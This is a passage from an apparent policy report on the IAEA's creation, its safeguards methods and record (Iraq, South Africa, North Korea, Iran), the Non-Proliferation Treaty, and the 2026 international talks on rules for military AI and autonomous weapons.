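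The bank also did little to supply civilian users. When the Soviet Union seemed likely to stay out, American diplomats saw no point in giving their own material to an international custodian. In November 1954 they instead suggested a clearing house that would pass requests to governments willing to supply material. They revived the proposal for a bank once the Soviet Union joined the talks, and Article IX of the Statute still allows the Agency to run its own depots. But many members of Congress preferred that the United States sell directly to chosen countries, under American safeguards. By the end of 1959 the United States had cooperation agreements with 42 countries. Uranium had become plentiful by then, and few countries had reactors that needed it. The Agency did not open its own fuel reserve until 2019, when it began storing low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for power stations whose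 supplies might fail.

### The Soviet reversal

The Soviet government first answered Eisenhower by asking for an unconditional promise never to use nuclear weapons. In April 1954 its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, also objected to the plan itself, saying that the contributions would be too small to reduce anyone's arsenal and that power reactors would produce more weapons material as a by-product. Gerard Smith, who advised Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, later admitted that he had to explain to Dulles that Molotov was the better informed of the two. When Soviet diplomats asked how the weapons material would be kept from spreading, the Americans could offer only that "ways could be found".

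The Americans replied to the first objection that they had never meant the agency to control weapons. The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, a confidential paper prepared for the 1956 conference on the Statute, records this reply without noting how far it departed from Eisenhower's speech. In that speech, he had listed reducing "the potential destructive power of the world's atomic stockpiles" among his aims, but by July 1954 his diplomats were describing the agency as a way to improve the atmosphere for disarmament talks.

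Dulles announced in September 1954 that the United States would go ahead without the Soviet Union if necessary. In November the Soviet government stopped insisting on a ban as a condition for talks about peaceful uses, and in July 1955 it joined the negotiations and offered its 50 kilograms. Holloway explains in *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that Soviet leaders saw a chance for political influence and scientific contacts, and did not want the United States to dominate peaceful nuclear energy worldwide.

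In October 1955 the Soviet government asked for a staff of inspectors with authority to examine installations in countries that received help. Holloway also found that it later backed India and other developing countries in opposing safeguards. Neither position carried much risk for the Soviet Union, because inspectors would go only to countries that received help or asked for inspection. The United States risked little for the same reason. The two governments could agree on this agency, after failing to agree on the one Baruch proposed, largely because it did not require either of them to open a plant to inspectors or give up a bomb.

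### India's objection

The first full draft came from eight Western governments and uranium suppliers: the United States, Britain, France, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and Portugal. After other countries complained at the United Nations that they had too little say, the group added the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India. These twelve wrote most of the final text in Washington between February and April 1956. The Wilson Center's *The Cold War, the Developing World, and the Creation of the IAEA*, a summary of an article by the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich, describes the Agency as the first major international organisation that developing countries did much to shape, and says the Americans and Soviets sometimes understood each other strikingly well.

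The sharpest dispute was between suppliers and recipients of assistance. The draft required inspections only in countries that received help, so a country that could build reactors with its own uranium and skills would avoid them. Developing countries feared that this would divide the world into atomic "haves" and "have-nots", according to the University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Early History*.

The physicist Homi Bhabha, who spoke for India, attacked several parts of the system. He argued that safeguards on natural uranium would favour countries with their own mines. Safeguards would also cover each new generation of material, such as plutonium made from imported uranium and then fuel made from that plutonium, so a country that started with foreign help might never be free of them. The draft also let the Agency demand custody of any plutonium a country had extracted but did not currently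 need. Bhabha warned that this would put recipients under the control of "23 gentlemen in Vienna", meaning the Agency's board.

Bhabha was right that the system was unequal, but India also had a practical interest. It was getting a research reactor, CIRUS, from Canada and planned to run it on natural uranium, the material it wanted to exempt from safeguards. Applying safeguards to every country would have removed the inequality, but no nuclear power was offering to accept them. Dropping safeguards altogether would also have removed it, but the United States might then have refused to supply anything.

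The Americans, with British and Canadian support, kept most of the system. India won a phrase limiting the Agency's rights to what is "relevant to the project or arrangement". The French and Swiss delegations found a compromise on plutonium that let a country keep what it needed for research and for reactors it was running or building. The Agency would have to return any surplus it held when the country needed it for those uses.

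Bechhoefer and Stein (1957) report in *Atoms for Peace* that 82 states attended the final conference in New York, which lasted just over a month. All of them supported the IAEA's statute, and 70 signed it on 26 October 1956.

### Who sits on the Board

The negotiators gave most of the power to a Board of Governors, so every government with a nuclear programme wanted a seat. All eight members of the original negotiating group asked for permanent seats. The group considered giving larger contributors more votes, but experts advised that nobody could value the contributions fairly.

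India proposed the solution, which gave seats to the five members most advanced in atomic technology, including uranium production, for as long as they kept that position. The most advanced member in each region not covered by those five would also have a seat. In practice the five were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada, and the regional seats went to Brazil, India, South Africa, Japan and Australia. Two seats went to smaller uranium producers and one to a supplier of technical help. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, elected ten more, for a total of 23.

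The formula counts technical capability of any kind. Fischer points out that a country with a military programme and no civilian one could in theory qualify. IAEA members have amended the Statute three times, each time to change the rules for the Board, which now has 35 seats.

Most Board decisions need a simple majority and the budget needs two-thirds, so no government has a veto. The General Conference approves the budget and the choice of Director General, but it can only send a budget back, not rewrite it. The Board also appoints inspectors and approves safeguards agreements. If a country's conduct is in doubt, the Board decides whether the country has broken its agreement.

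### What the Statute allows

Under Article II of its Statute, the IAEA must try to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. It must also ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses assistance it has provided or supervised to further any military purpose, which includes submarine reactors as well as bombs. This duty does not extend to activities with which the Agency has no connection.

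Article III allows the Agency to support research, supply materials and equipment, spread information, train scientists and set safety standards. It may also apply safeguards to its own assistance, to deals between states that request safeguards, and to any nuclear activity that a state volunteers for inspection. Thailand proposed the last of these, evidently at American prompting. Some delegates thought it naive because they could not imagine that a government would voluntarily accept inspectors. The provision later became a legal basis for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

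Article III also requires the Agency to act in line with United Nations policies on disarmament, but gives it no authority to count, limit or remove any state's weapons. A state does not violate the Statute by building nuclear weapons without the Agency's help if it has never promised not to build them.

Where safeguards apply, Article XII gives the Agency considerable rights. It may:

- examine the design of reactors and other plants before approving them;
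- require operators to keep records and send in reports;
- approve the method for extracting plutonium from used fuel;
- send inspectors with "access at all times to all places and data" that concern the safeguarded items, and to the people who work with them.

India's phrase limits this broad language to the project or arrangement in question. Inspectors at a safeguarded reactor therefore have no right to search the rest of the country for secret plants. The consultants of 1946 had assigned that task to their proposed Atomic Development Authority.

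If inspectors find a violation, they report it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to correct it and informs all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not comply within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference can also suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote.

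These penalties take away benefits, so they do little to a state that no longer needs the Agency's help. Only the Security Council can order anything harsher, such as economic sanctions. The Soviet Union had proposed linking the Agency to the Council. No state can veto the Board's verdict, but the Council's permanent members can still block serious punishment with the veto that Baruch had tried to remove.

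### A slow start

The Statute came into force on 29 July 1957, after 26 states had ratified it. The Agency had 59 members by the end of its first General Conference in October. Its budget for 1958 was about $3.5 million, and it hoped to raise another $250,000 in voluntary contributions for fellowships.

The Board met six or seven times in 1958, often for a week at a time, and argued about who should represent China and whether to admit East Germany. The United States had insisted that an American, the congressman Sterling Cole, be Director General, although many delegates had expected a scientist from a neutral country. Ralph Bunche, a senior United Nations official, remarked that the Cold War raged more fiercely in the Agency's boardroom than at the United Nations.

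For several years the Agency had no safeguards system and nothing to safeguard. Euratom, a nuclear body formed by six Western European countries, inspected the materials they received from the United States. Most other American exports were under American safeguards. The Agency's first safeguards rules, from 1961, covered only reactors with a heat output below 100 megawatts, far too small for a commercial power station. Its first inspection took place in 1962 at NORA, a research reactor in Norway. The same year the United States placed four of its own small reactors under Agency safeguards, where inspectors could practise.

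American and Soviet views on safeguards began to converge in 1963, as both governments worried more about new nuclear powers. The Agency then extended its rules to large reactors and took over inspections from supplier countries. Until then it had worked on technical assistance and on radioactive isotopes for medicine, farming and research. Roehrlich, in *Inspectors for Peace*, describes it as mainly a scientific and technical organisation for its first decade. She argues that the Agency's legitimacy depended on promoting nuclear technology as well as policing it. India's conduct in 1956 supports her argument, since a government that disliked inspection so much had little reason to join a body that only carried out inspections.

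### Did Atoms for Peace spread the bomb?

The British writer Leonard Beaton complained in 1966 that "only a social psychologist" could explain why nuclear powers spread the industry behind their weapons in the belief that this made the world safer. Ten years earlier, American officials preparing for talks on safeguards had recognised that success in promoting atomic energy tended to undermine control of it, and they doubted that effective inspection was technically possible. One task force estimated that a medium-sized chemical plant would need 40 full-time inspectors.

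India is the critics' best example. Canada supplied the CIRUS reactor and the United States the heavy water it needed to run. India promised to use them for peaceful purposes, but the Agency did not inspect the reactor. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel and used it in a 1974 nuclear explosion that it called peaceful. In 1978 Congress tightened American export law so much that Fischer treats that year as the end of Atoms for Peace.

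Fischer defends the policy by arguing that the technology would have spread anyway. Norway and the Netherlands had already built a reactor without American help, and he thought only the American government was interested in attaching controls. John Hall, who ran international affairs at the US Atomic Energy Commission, argued at the time that an American withdrawal would leave the market to less careful suppliers. The Soviet Union asked its customers only to promise peaceful use and return their spent fuel. After the Suez crisis of 1956, France agreed to provide Israel with a reactor at Dimona and the technology to extract plutonium, and Israel used them to build bombs. Atoms for Peace did not cause that sale, and the Agency had no say in it.

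Fischer helped to negotiate the Statute and worked for the Agency until 1981, so he was defending his life's work, but his point about other suppliers is sound. His argument is weaker on timing, because even if the technology was bound to spread, the superpowers sped it up by competing for friends. Senator John Pastore warned that if the Soviet Union were first to bring atomic energy to the poor countries of Asia, "we shall have lost the battle". The United States signed dozens of agreements before the Agency inspected anything. American safeguards covered much of the gap, though CIRUS shows that a supplier could also accept a promise alone.

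Most countries that received help never built a bomb. Fischer estimated that 40 to 50 countries were technically able to make a simple one by 1997, and he thought nearly all of them had chosen not to more because of alliances and security concerns than because of technology. That weakens the claim that reactors lead to weapons. It also means the policy helped create many potential nuclear powers and relied on politics to restrain them.

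The disclosures of 1955 are harder to defend than the reactors, because inspectors can watch a reactor for as long as it runs, but no government could take back information once it was published. That August, some 1,500 delegates met in Geneva for a United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, where governments competed to release their secrets. France even published the method for extracting plutonium from spent fuel.

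## How do IAEA inspections work, and how well have they worked?

IAEA safeguards are designed to make early discovery likely if a country takes nuclear material for a bomb. This should deter governments from cheating and give other countries time to react if one does, but inspectors cannot stop a country from taking the material. They have a good record with declared material but have been poor at finding secret plants, although their powers to look for them have grown since the 1990s.

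### From declaration to report

A country first tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has, where it keeps the material and how its plants are designed. Inspectors compare each plant with its design drawings, because an undeclared pipe could let an operator remove material before it is measured.

The IAEA then divides each plant into zones. The operator records everything that enters or leaves a zone and regularly takes stock of what is inside. Suppose a zone starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left. If the operator finds only 590 kg, the missing 10 kg is "material unaccounted for". It may be stuck in the pipes or lost in waste, the measurements may be slightly wrong, or someone may have taken it.

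Inspectors make their own measurements to check the operator's figures. They weigh containers, use radiation detectors to identify the material inside, and send samples to the IAEA's laboratories near Vienna. They rarely need to check everything. If an operator has emptied 10 of 100 containers, an inspector who opens 20 at random has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one empty container.

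The IAEA relies on seals and cameras between inspectors' visits. An intact seal shows that nobody has opened a container since an inspector last measured its contents. Cameras record activity at places such as the ponds where power stations keep used fuel. If a country removes this equipment, the gap in the record may be permanent. Iran removed many of the IAEA's cameras and monitoring devices in June 2022, and the IAEA (2025) reported that it would never be able to fully reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran had made since then.

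Analysts in Vienna compare the inspection results with satellite images, trade records and each country's reports. Each year the IAEA gives its Board of Governors a conclusion about every country under safeguards.

### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA's basic unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. *Unsafeguardable*, a critical study of enrichment and plutonium plants, gives this as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20 per cent uranium-235). Critics consider these figures too high, since the Nagasaki bomb used only about 6 kg of plutonium.

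The IAEA also aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month if the material is ready for use in a bomb. The goal is three months for plutonium still inside used fuel, because a country would first have to extract it, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

*Adequacy of IAEA's safeguards for achieving timely detection* explains that the IAEA bases these goals on how long a country would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA cautiously assumes that the country has already built and tested everything else. Even so, inspectors could meet the one-month goal for the most dangerous material and still be too late, because the IAEA estimates that a country could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days.

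### Why accounting is not enough

Power stations are fairly easy to safeguard because their fuel comes in large assemblies that inspectors can count. Plants that enrich uranium, extract plutonium or make fuel handle gases, liquids and powders, which inspectors can only measure. In 1980 the IAEA said it had extensive experience with power reactors but limited experience with plutonium extraction. It had not yet safeguarded any enrichment plants.

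Japan's Rokkasho plant was planned to handle about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. If the uncertainty in the annual balance of a plant that size is 1 per cent, the standard deviation is 80 kg. The records will then often show tens of kilograms missing or extra, even if nobody takes anything.

The IAEA therefore has to decide how large a shortfall should raise an alarm. To keep false alarms to 5 per cent, it must set the threshold at 1.65 standard deviations, or 132 kg. But if someone takes exactly 132 kg, measurement error will push the apparent loss below the threshold half the time. To be 95 per cent sure of an alarm, the true loss has to be another 1.65 standard deviations higher:

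(1.65 + 1.65) × 80 kg = 264 kg

That is 33 significant quantities. The plant would need an uncertainty of about 0.03 per cent to detect the loss of one with the same confidence.

Taking stock more often helps detect a sudden theft, but it helps much less with a slow one. In one month the plant handles about 667 kg, so with the same 1 per cent measurement error the standard deviation falls to 6.7 kg and the detectable loss to 22 kg. Someone who took 8 kg over a year would remove only about 0.7 kg a month, a tenth of a standard deviation. Adding up the monthly balances would help if the errors were random, but a badly calibrated instrument is wrong in the same direction every time.

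This problem arose at Japan's pilot plant at Tokai. In 2003 Japan disclosed that it could not account for 206 kg of plutonium, about 3 per cent of what the plant had handled over 25 years. Officials later recalculated the losses and reduced the unexplained part to 59 kg. There is no evidence that anyone stole it, but accounting alone could not rule out theft.

Inspectors at such plants therefore also watch for material moving where it should not. They put cameras and radiation detectors along the possible exits, install sensors in tanks, and may stay on site while the plant is running. A thief would have to get past these measures as well as hide the loss in the accounts.

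Critics doubt that this is enough. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the IAEA could not meet its own detection goals at large plutonium plants, as *Can nuclear fuel production in Iran and elsewhere be safeguarded against diversion* recounts. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014) announced a study with a similar finding and urged governments to halt the spread of enrichment and plutonium extraction. No country is known to have built a bomb with material it secretly took from an inspected plant, but this is weak evidence that inspections work, because very few countries without nuclear weapons have had plants this large.

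### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and wider powers

In the 1960s the IAEA's agreements covered particular plants or shipments, so a country could legally run an uninspected reactor next to an inspected one. India, Pakistan and Israel still have agreements of this type.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 went much further by requiring members that gave up the right to nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear powers are the countries that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and not to help others get the bomb. Any member can withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme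 interests.

In 1971 the IAEA's Board approved a model for the "comprehensive" agreements that the treaty required. A country with such an agreement must declare all its nuclear material, wherever it came from. But industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would expose their commercial secrets, and the model confined routine inspections to agreed points within declared plants. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it rarely knew where to look. In practice, inspectors checked whether declarations were correct but had few ways to find out whether they were complete.

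The Additional Protocol of 1997 was a response to the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. A country that accepts it must report on uranium mines, nuclear research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles. These particles can reveal that someone enriched uranium in a building, and to what level.

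Countries choose whether to accept the protocol. According to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 182 states had comprehensive agreements in force that year, and 137 of those also had the protocol. For 75 of the 137, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For nearly all the others, it could conclude only that declared material was in peaceful use. The wider conclusion takes years of work, so its absence doesn't mean the IAEA suspected a state. In a brochure, the IAEA complains that its funding has not kept up with demand for safeguards.

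Inspectors still have no power to halt a programme. However, *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the IAEA as an example of institutional veto power and calls for similar vetoes over military uses of AI research.

### What lies outside safeguards

The five recognised nuclear powers have volunteered some of their civilian plants for inspection, but they do not have to accept safeguards on their weapons or on the plants that supply them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. IAEA inspectors therefore do not check any of the world's nuclear warheads.

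Comprehensive agreements also have a gap for military uses other than explosives, such as nuclear-powered submarines, which the treaty does not ban. A country can ask to withdraw uranium from normal safeguards while it fuels a submarine, provided it agrees on arrangements with the IAEA and returns the uranium to safeguards afterwards. No country has yet used this provision, but Australia, which plans to acquire nuclear submarines from the United States and Britain, is likely to be among the first. American and British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, which inspectors cannot easily measure inside a sealed reactor whose design is secret.

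### Iraq

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969, and by the 1980s inspectors were visiting its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year. They consistently found the declared uranium in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was spending heavily on a secret enrichment programme, and part of that work took place in other buildings at Tuwaitha. One of its main methods was electromagnetic separation, which the Americans had used in the Second World War and had long since declassified.

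After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also planned to take the highly enriched uranium in its inspected research reactors, which held roughly enough for one bomb. Engineers hoped to finish before inspectors noticed, but Allied bombing in January 1991 stopped them.

The Security Council then gave inspectors almost unlimited access as a condition of the ceasefire. With help from American intelligence and defectors, they found the secret programme within months and later dismantled it. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Council it had no evidence that the programme had been revived. The United States invaded anyway, and its own search teams found no such evidence either. The inspections in Iraq worked very well, but the inspectors had such wide powers only because Iraq had lost a war.

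### South Africa

South Africa built six bombs in the 1970s and 1980s, using uranium from an enrichment plant that the IAEA did not inspect. It dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and President F. W. de Klerk revealed in March 1993 that they had existed.

Inspectors had to establish whether the country had declared all the weapons uranium it had ever made. They calculated the enrichment plant's output from years of operating records and compared it with the uranium in storage. The figures did not match at first, but after further work the IAEA found the remaining difference consistent with normal uncertainty. It also found no sign that any part of the weapons programme survived.

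This was an impressive investigation, but it depended on a government that wanted the world to believe it, opened its files and let inspectors visit former weapons sites. Even so, nobody could account for every kilogram of material. A similar check on the United States or Russia would involve hundreds of tons of material and several decades of records.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement did not come into force until April 1992. It declared that it had extracted about 90 grams of plutonium, all in one operation in 1990.

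Inspectors could check this because plutonium-241, an isotope in separated plutonium, slowly decays into americium-241. Extraction removes the americium that has built up until then, so the amount in a sample shows when someone last purified the plutonium. Samples from North Korea's plant suggested several extractions over about three years. The country had probably made more plutonium than it had admitted, though inspectors could not tell from the samples how much.

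In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors, and inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze. The deal collapsed in late 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea removed the seals and cameras, expelled the inspectors and left the treaty in January 2003. It tested a bomb in October 2006.

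Safeguards worked as intended in 1992, when inspectors found within months that North Korea had made a false declaration. The Board reported the country to the Security Council in 1993 and again in 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006. The early warning still gave governments time to act, and the 1994 deal kept the known plutonium plants idle for eight years.

### Iran

Iran has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 1974. In 2002 an opposition group exposed two undeclared nuclear sites, and inspectors then uncovered many years of secret work. The IAEA believes that Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, which Iran has always denied. The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and sanctions followed.

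A 2015 agreement with six powers limited Iran's enrichment and gave inspectors extra access. The United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 and stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, that stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the stock.

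On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement by failing for years to explain undeclared material and activities at several sites. The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month.

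By November 2025 the IAEA had inspected many of the sites that the attacks had not damaged, according to its director general, Rafael Grossi (IAEA, 2025). American and Israeli forces attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station, most recently on 12–15 September. They have had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025. They still do not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains uranium, according to a confidential IAEA report of 13 November described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA is supposed to check material like Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent every month, but by November 2026 it had not done so for 17 months. In February 2026 satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where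 Iran had stored some of this uranium.

On 9 September 2026, the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Russia and China, which can veto any action in the Council, voted against. Grossi appealed to the Council for access in October (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In November, four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

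Iran says it will resume full safeguards when conditions permit, but that it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens its nuclear sites. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), it also worries about leaks after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on its programme. The Western governments reply, in the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), that there is no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors out and that no country may suspend its safeguards agreement.

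The Western governments have the stronger legal case, since the agreement has no exception for countries under attack. But Iran's fear illustrates the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe, because an inspector who found the uranium would also have identified a target. Iran also has a less innocent reason to refuse, since uncertainty about the stock gives it bargaining power.

Iran shows how much safeguards depend on inspectors' access. Until June 2025, inspectors knew the size of its most dangerous stock of uranium to within a few kilograms. The bombing that month damaged or destroyed most of Iran's known enrichment plants, but it also led Iran to shut the inspectors out. No one can say whether the bombing made an Iranian nuclear weapon less likely without knowing what has happened to the uranium.

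### Did the treaty slow the spread of the bomb?

Ten countries have built nuclear weapons. Five did so before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, and South Africa joined only after giving up its bombs. North Korea is the only country that joined the treaty and later built a bomb. None of the nearly 190 other members without nuclear weapons has built one, although a few, including Iraq and Libya, had secret programmes.

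Governments chose whether to join the treaty, so it may be less effective than this comparison suggests. Most members probably never wanted a bomb, while India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out because they wanted to keep the option of building one. If so, the comparison may mainly reflect what countries already intended to do.

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 study. They used each country's record of joining other treaties to estimate how willing it was to accept international commitments in general, then compared members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty with non-members that had similar estimates. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

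This is better evidence than the simple count, but willingness to sign treaties on trade or human rights is only a rough guide to whether a government wants the bomb. Few countries have ever had a weapons programme, so a handful of cases can affect the result. The study also measures membership of the treaty, so it is hard to tell how much inspections contributed.

American pressure also complicates estimates of the treaty's effect, because restraint that the United States imposed may be wrongly attributed to the treaty in statistical models. South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s and joined the treaty in 1975, while the United States was pressing it to stop and threatening to withhold support. Taiwan was already bound by the treaty when the United States forced it to end weapons work, first in the 1970s and again in 1988. But the treaty and American pressure also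 reinforced each other, since the treaty gave the United States a rule to enforce, and in Taiwan inspectors helped to raise the alarm.

The treaty probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. It worked best on governments that were undecided about getting the bomb, or that depended on an ally who opposed it. It did little to stop North Korea, which was willing to accept isolation.

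### The 2026 review conference

Members of the treaty meet about every five years to review it. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that an important obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats said that the United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on inspected Iranian sites.

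Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that regional disputes also caused the 2015 and 2022 conferences to fail, and argues that these meetings should not focus on such issues. That might make agreement easier, but Iran's complaint concerns the treaty's central bargain. Two nuclear-armed states, one outside the treaty, had bombed plants that Iran, a treaty member, had placed under safeguards. Other governments may conclude that accepting inspectors offers little protection.

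The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called the third failure "disastrous for this regime". The legal effect is small, because members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995 and inspections continue under separate agreements. No country left after the failures of 2015 and 2022, and only North Korea has ever withdrawn.

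## What rules for military AI exist today?

No treaty written specifically for military AI is in force. Armed forces that use AI must obey the older laws of war, which apply to every weapon, and many governments have added political promises that nobody can enforce. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years drafting a text, without deciding whether it will be binding. The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention are binding, but the first exempts systems used only for military purposes and the second leaves out national defence.

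### The laws of war

International humanitarian law restricts how armed forces fight. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians. They must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must take feasible precautions, such as checking that a target is what it seems to be. These basic rules bind every state, including those that never joined the relevant treaties, and they still apply when a commander uses an AI system such as Maven to pick targets.

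Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty with about 175 members, also requires states to review whether each new weapon would be legal. Russia and China are members. The United States isn't, though the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own policy. Governments do not have to publish these reviews. A commission set up under the protocol can investigate serious violations, but only where states accept its authority. It did not begin its first investigation until 2017.

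Software makes such reviews harder because an approved targeting model, unlike an approved rifle, may behave differently after an update or in unfamiliar terrain. French and American diplomats said in September 2026 that governments still had to work out how to review modified systems, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. Responsibility is also difficult to assign. A state answers for violations by its forces, but a war crime generally requires intent, so an officer who launches an autonomous weapon that unexpectedly kills civilians may not have committed one.

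Russia sees no need for further restrictions. Its delegate told the meeting that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that these weapons could reduce harm to civilians. Some may, since a drone that recognises a tank could do less damage than an artillery barrage. This is a reason to permit the weapons that reduce harm, but it doesn't show how to tell which ones do.

### Banning some systems and regulating others

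Most supporters of new rules want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. They disagree about what belongs in the ban.

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, proposed broad rules for autonomous weapons. The rules would ban weapons whose effects users cannot adequately understand or predict, and weapons designed to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, they would limit the types of target, the area and duration of use, and the situations in which forces may use them, and would require human supervision. An army could still use a system that shoots down incoming missiles, but not a drone that finds and attacks soldiers on its own.

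France and several other governments have supported a narrower version, which would ban systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulate the others so that they do. This would change much less, because weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians are already illegal. Its value would come from governments agreeing on what human control requires in practice, so that a commander could no longer claim that a brief glance at a screen was enough.

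### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. North Korea and Iran have not joined. The convention's restrictions are mostly in five attached protocols on particular weapons. In 1995 its parties banned blinding lasers, before any army had used them widely. They adopted the latest protocol, on unexploded munitions, in 2003.

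According to UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office, the parties told a group of government experts in 2023 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The experts met for 30 days over three years. On the last day of the talks, three diplomats told Le Poidevin, a Reuters reporter, that opposition from the United States and Russia made agreement doubtful. The group adopted its report a few hours later, early on 5 September.

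The group's Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, called the outcome "a monumental result". The report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is and confirms that humanitarian law applies to it. It requires human judgement and control to ensure compliance, lists ways to reduce risks during a weapon's life, and covers accountability.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, described lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. That definition would not cover decision-support systems such as Maven if a person orders each attack, however little time that person has to check the target.

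Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists what the group removed at the insistence of Russia, the United States and others. The final text no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Earlier drafts covered all international law, but the final text refers only to humanitarian law, so it omits human rights law, which matters when police or occupying forces use such weapons. The group did keep a requirement that people can understand a weapon's likely effects in different circumstances, which preserves some of what the deleted terms covered.

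Austria's delegate complained that a few countries had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama's delegate regretted the loss of practical guidance on how people should exercise control. Turkey stated, in another United Nations transcript, that the elements create no new legal obligations. The report has no legal force, but the deletions may matter for years because any treaty drafted in Geneva will probably start from the report.

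### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's parties held their review conference, which takes place about every five years, from 16 to 20 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026. According to *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), he now asked delegates to move towards negotiating one with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

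Early in the week, most delegations supported a proposal by Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru that states negotiate a draft protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was then weakened behind closed doors. By Thursday evening, delegates had bracketed all its main provisions as disputed. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term few people could explain, and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the text still required the experts to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to all of this, and by 3:30 the text required them only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

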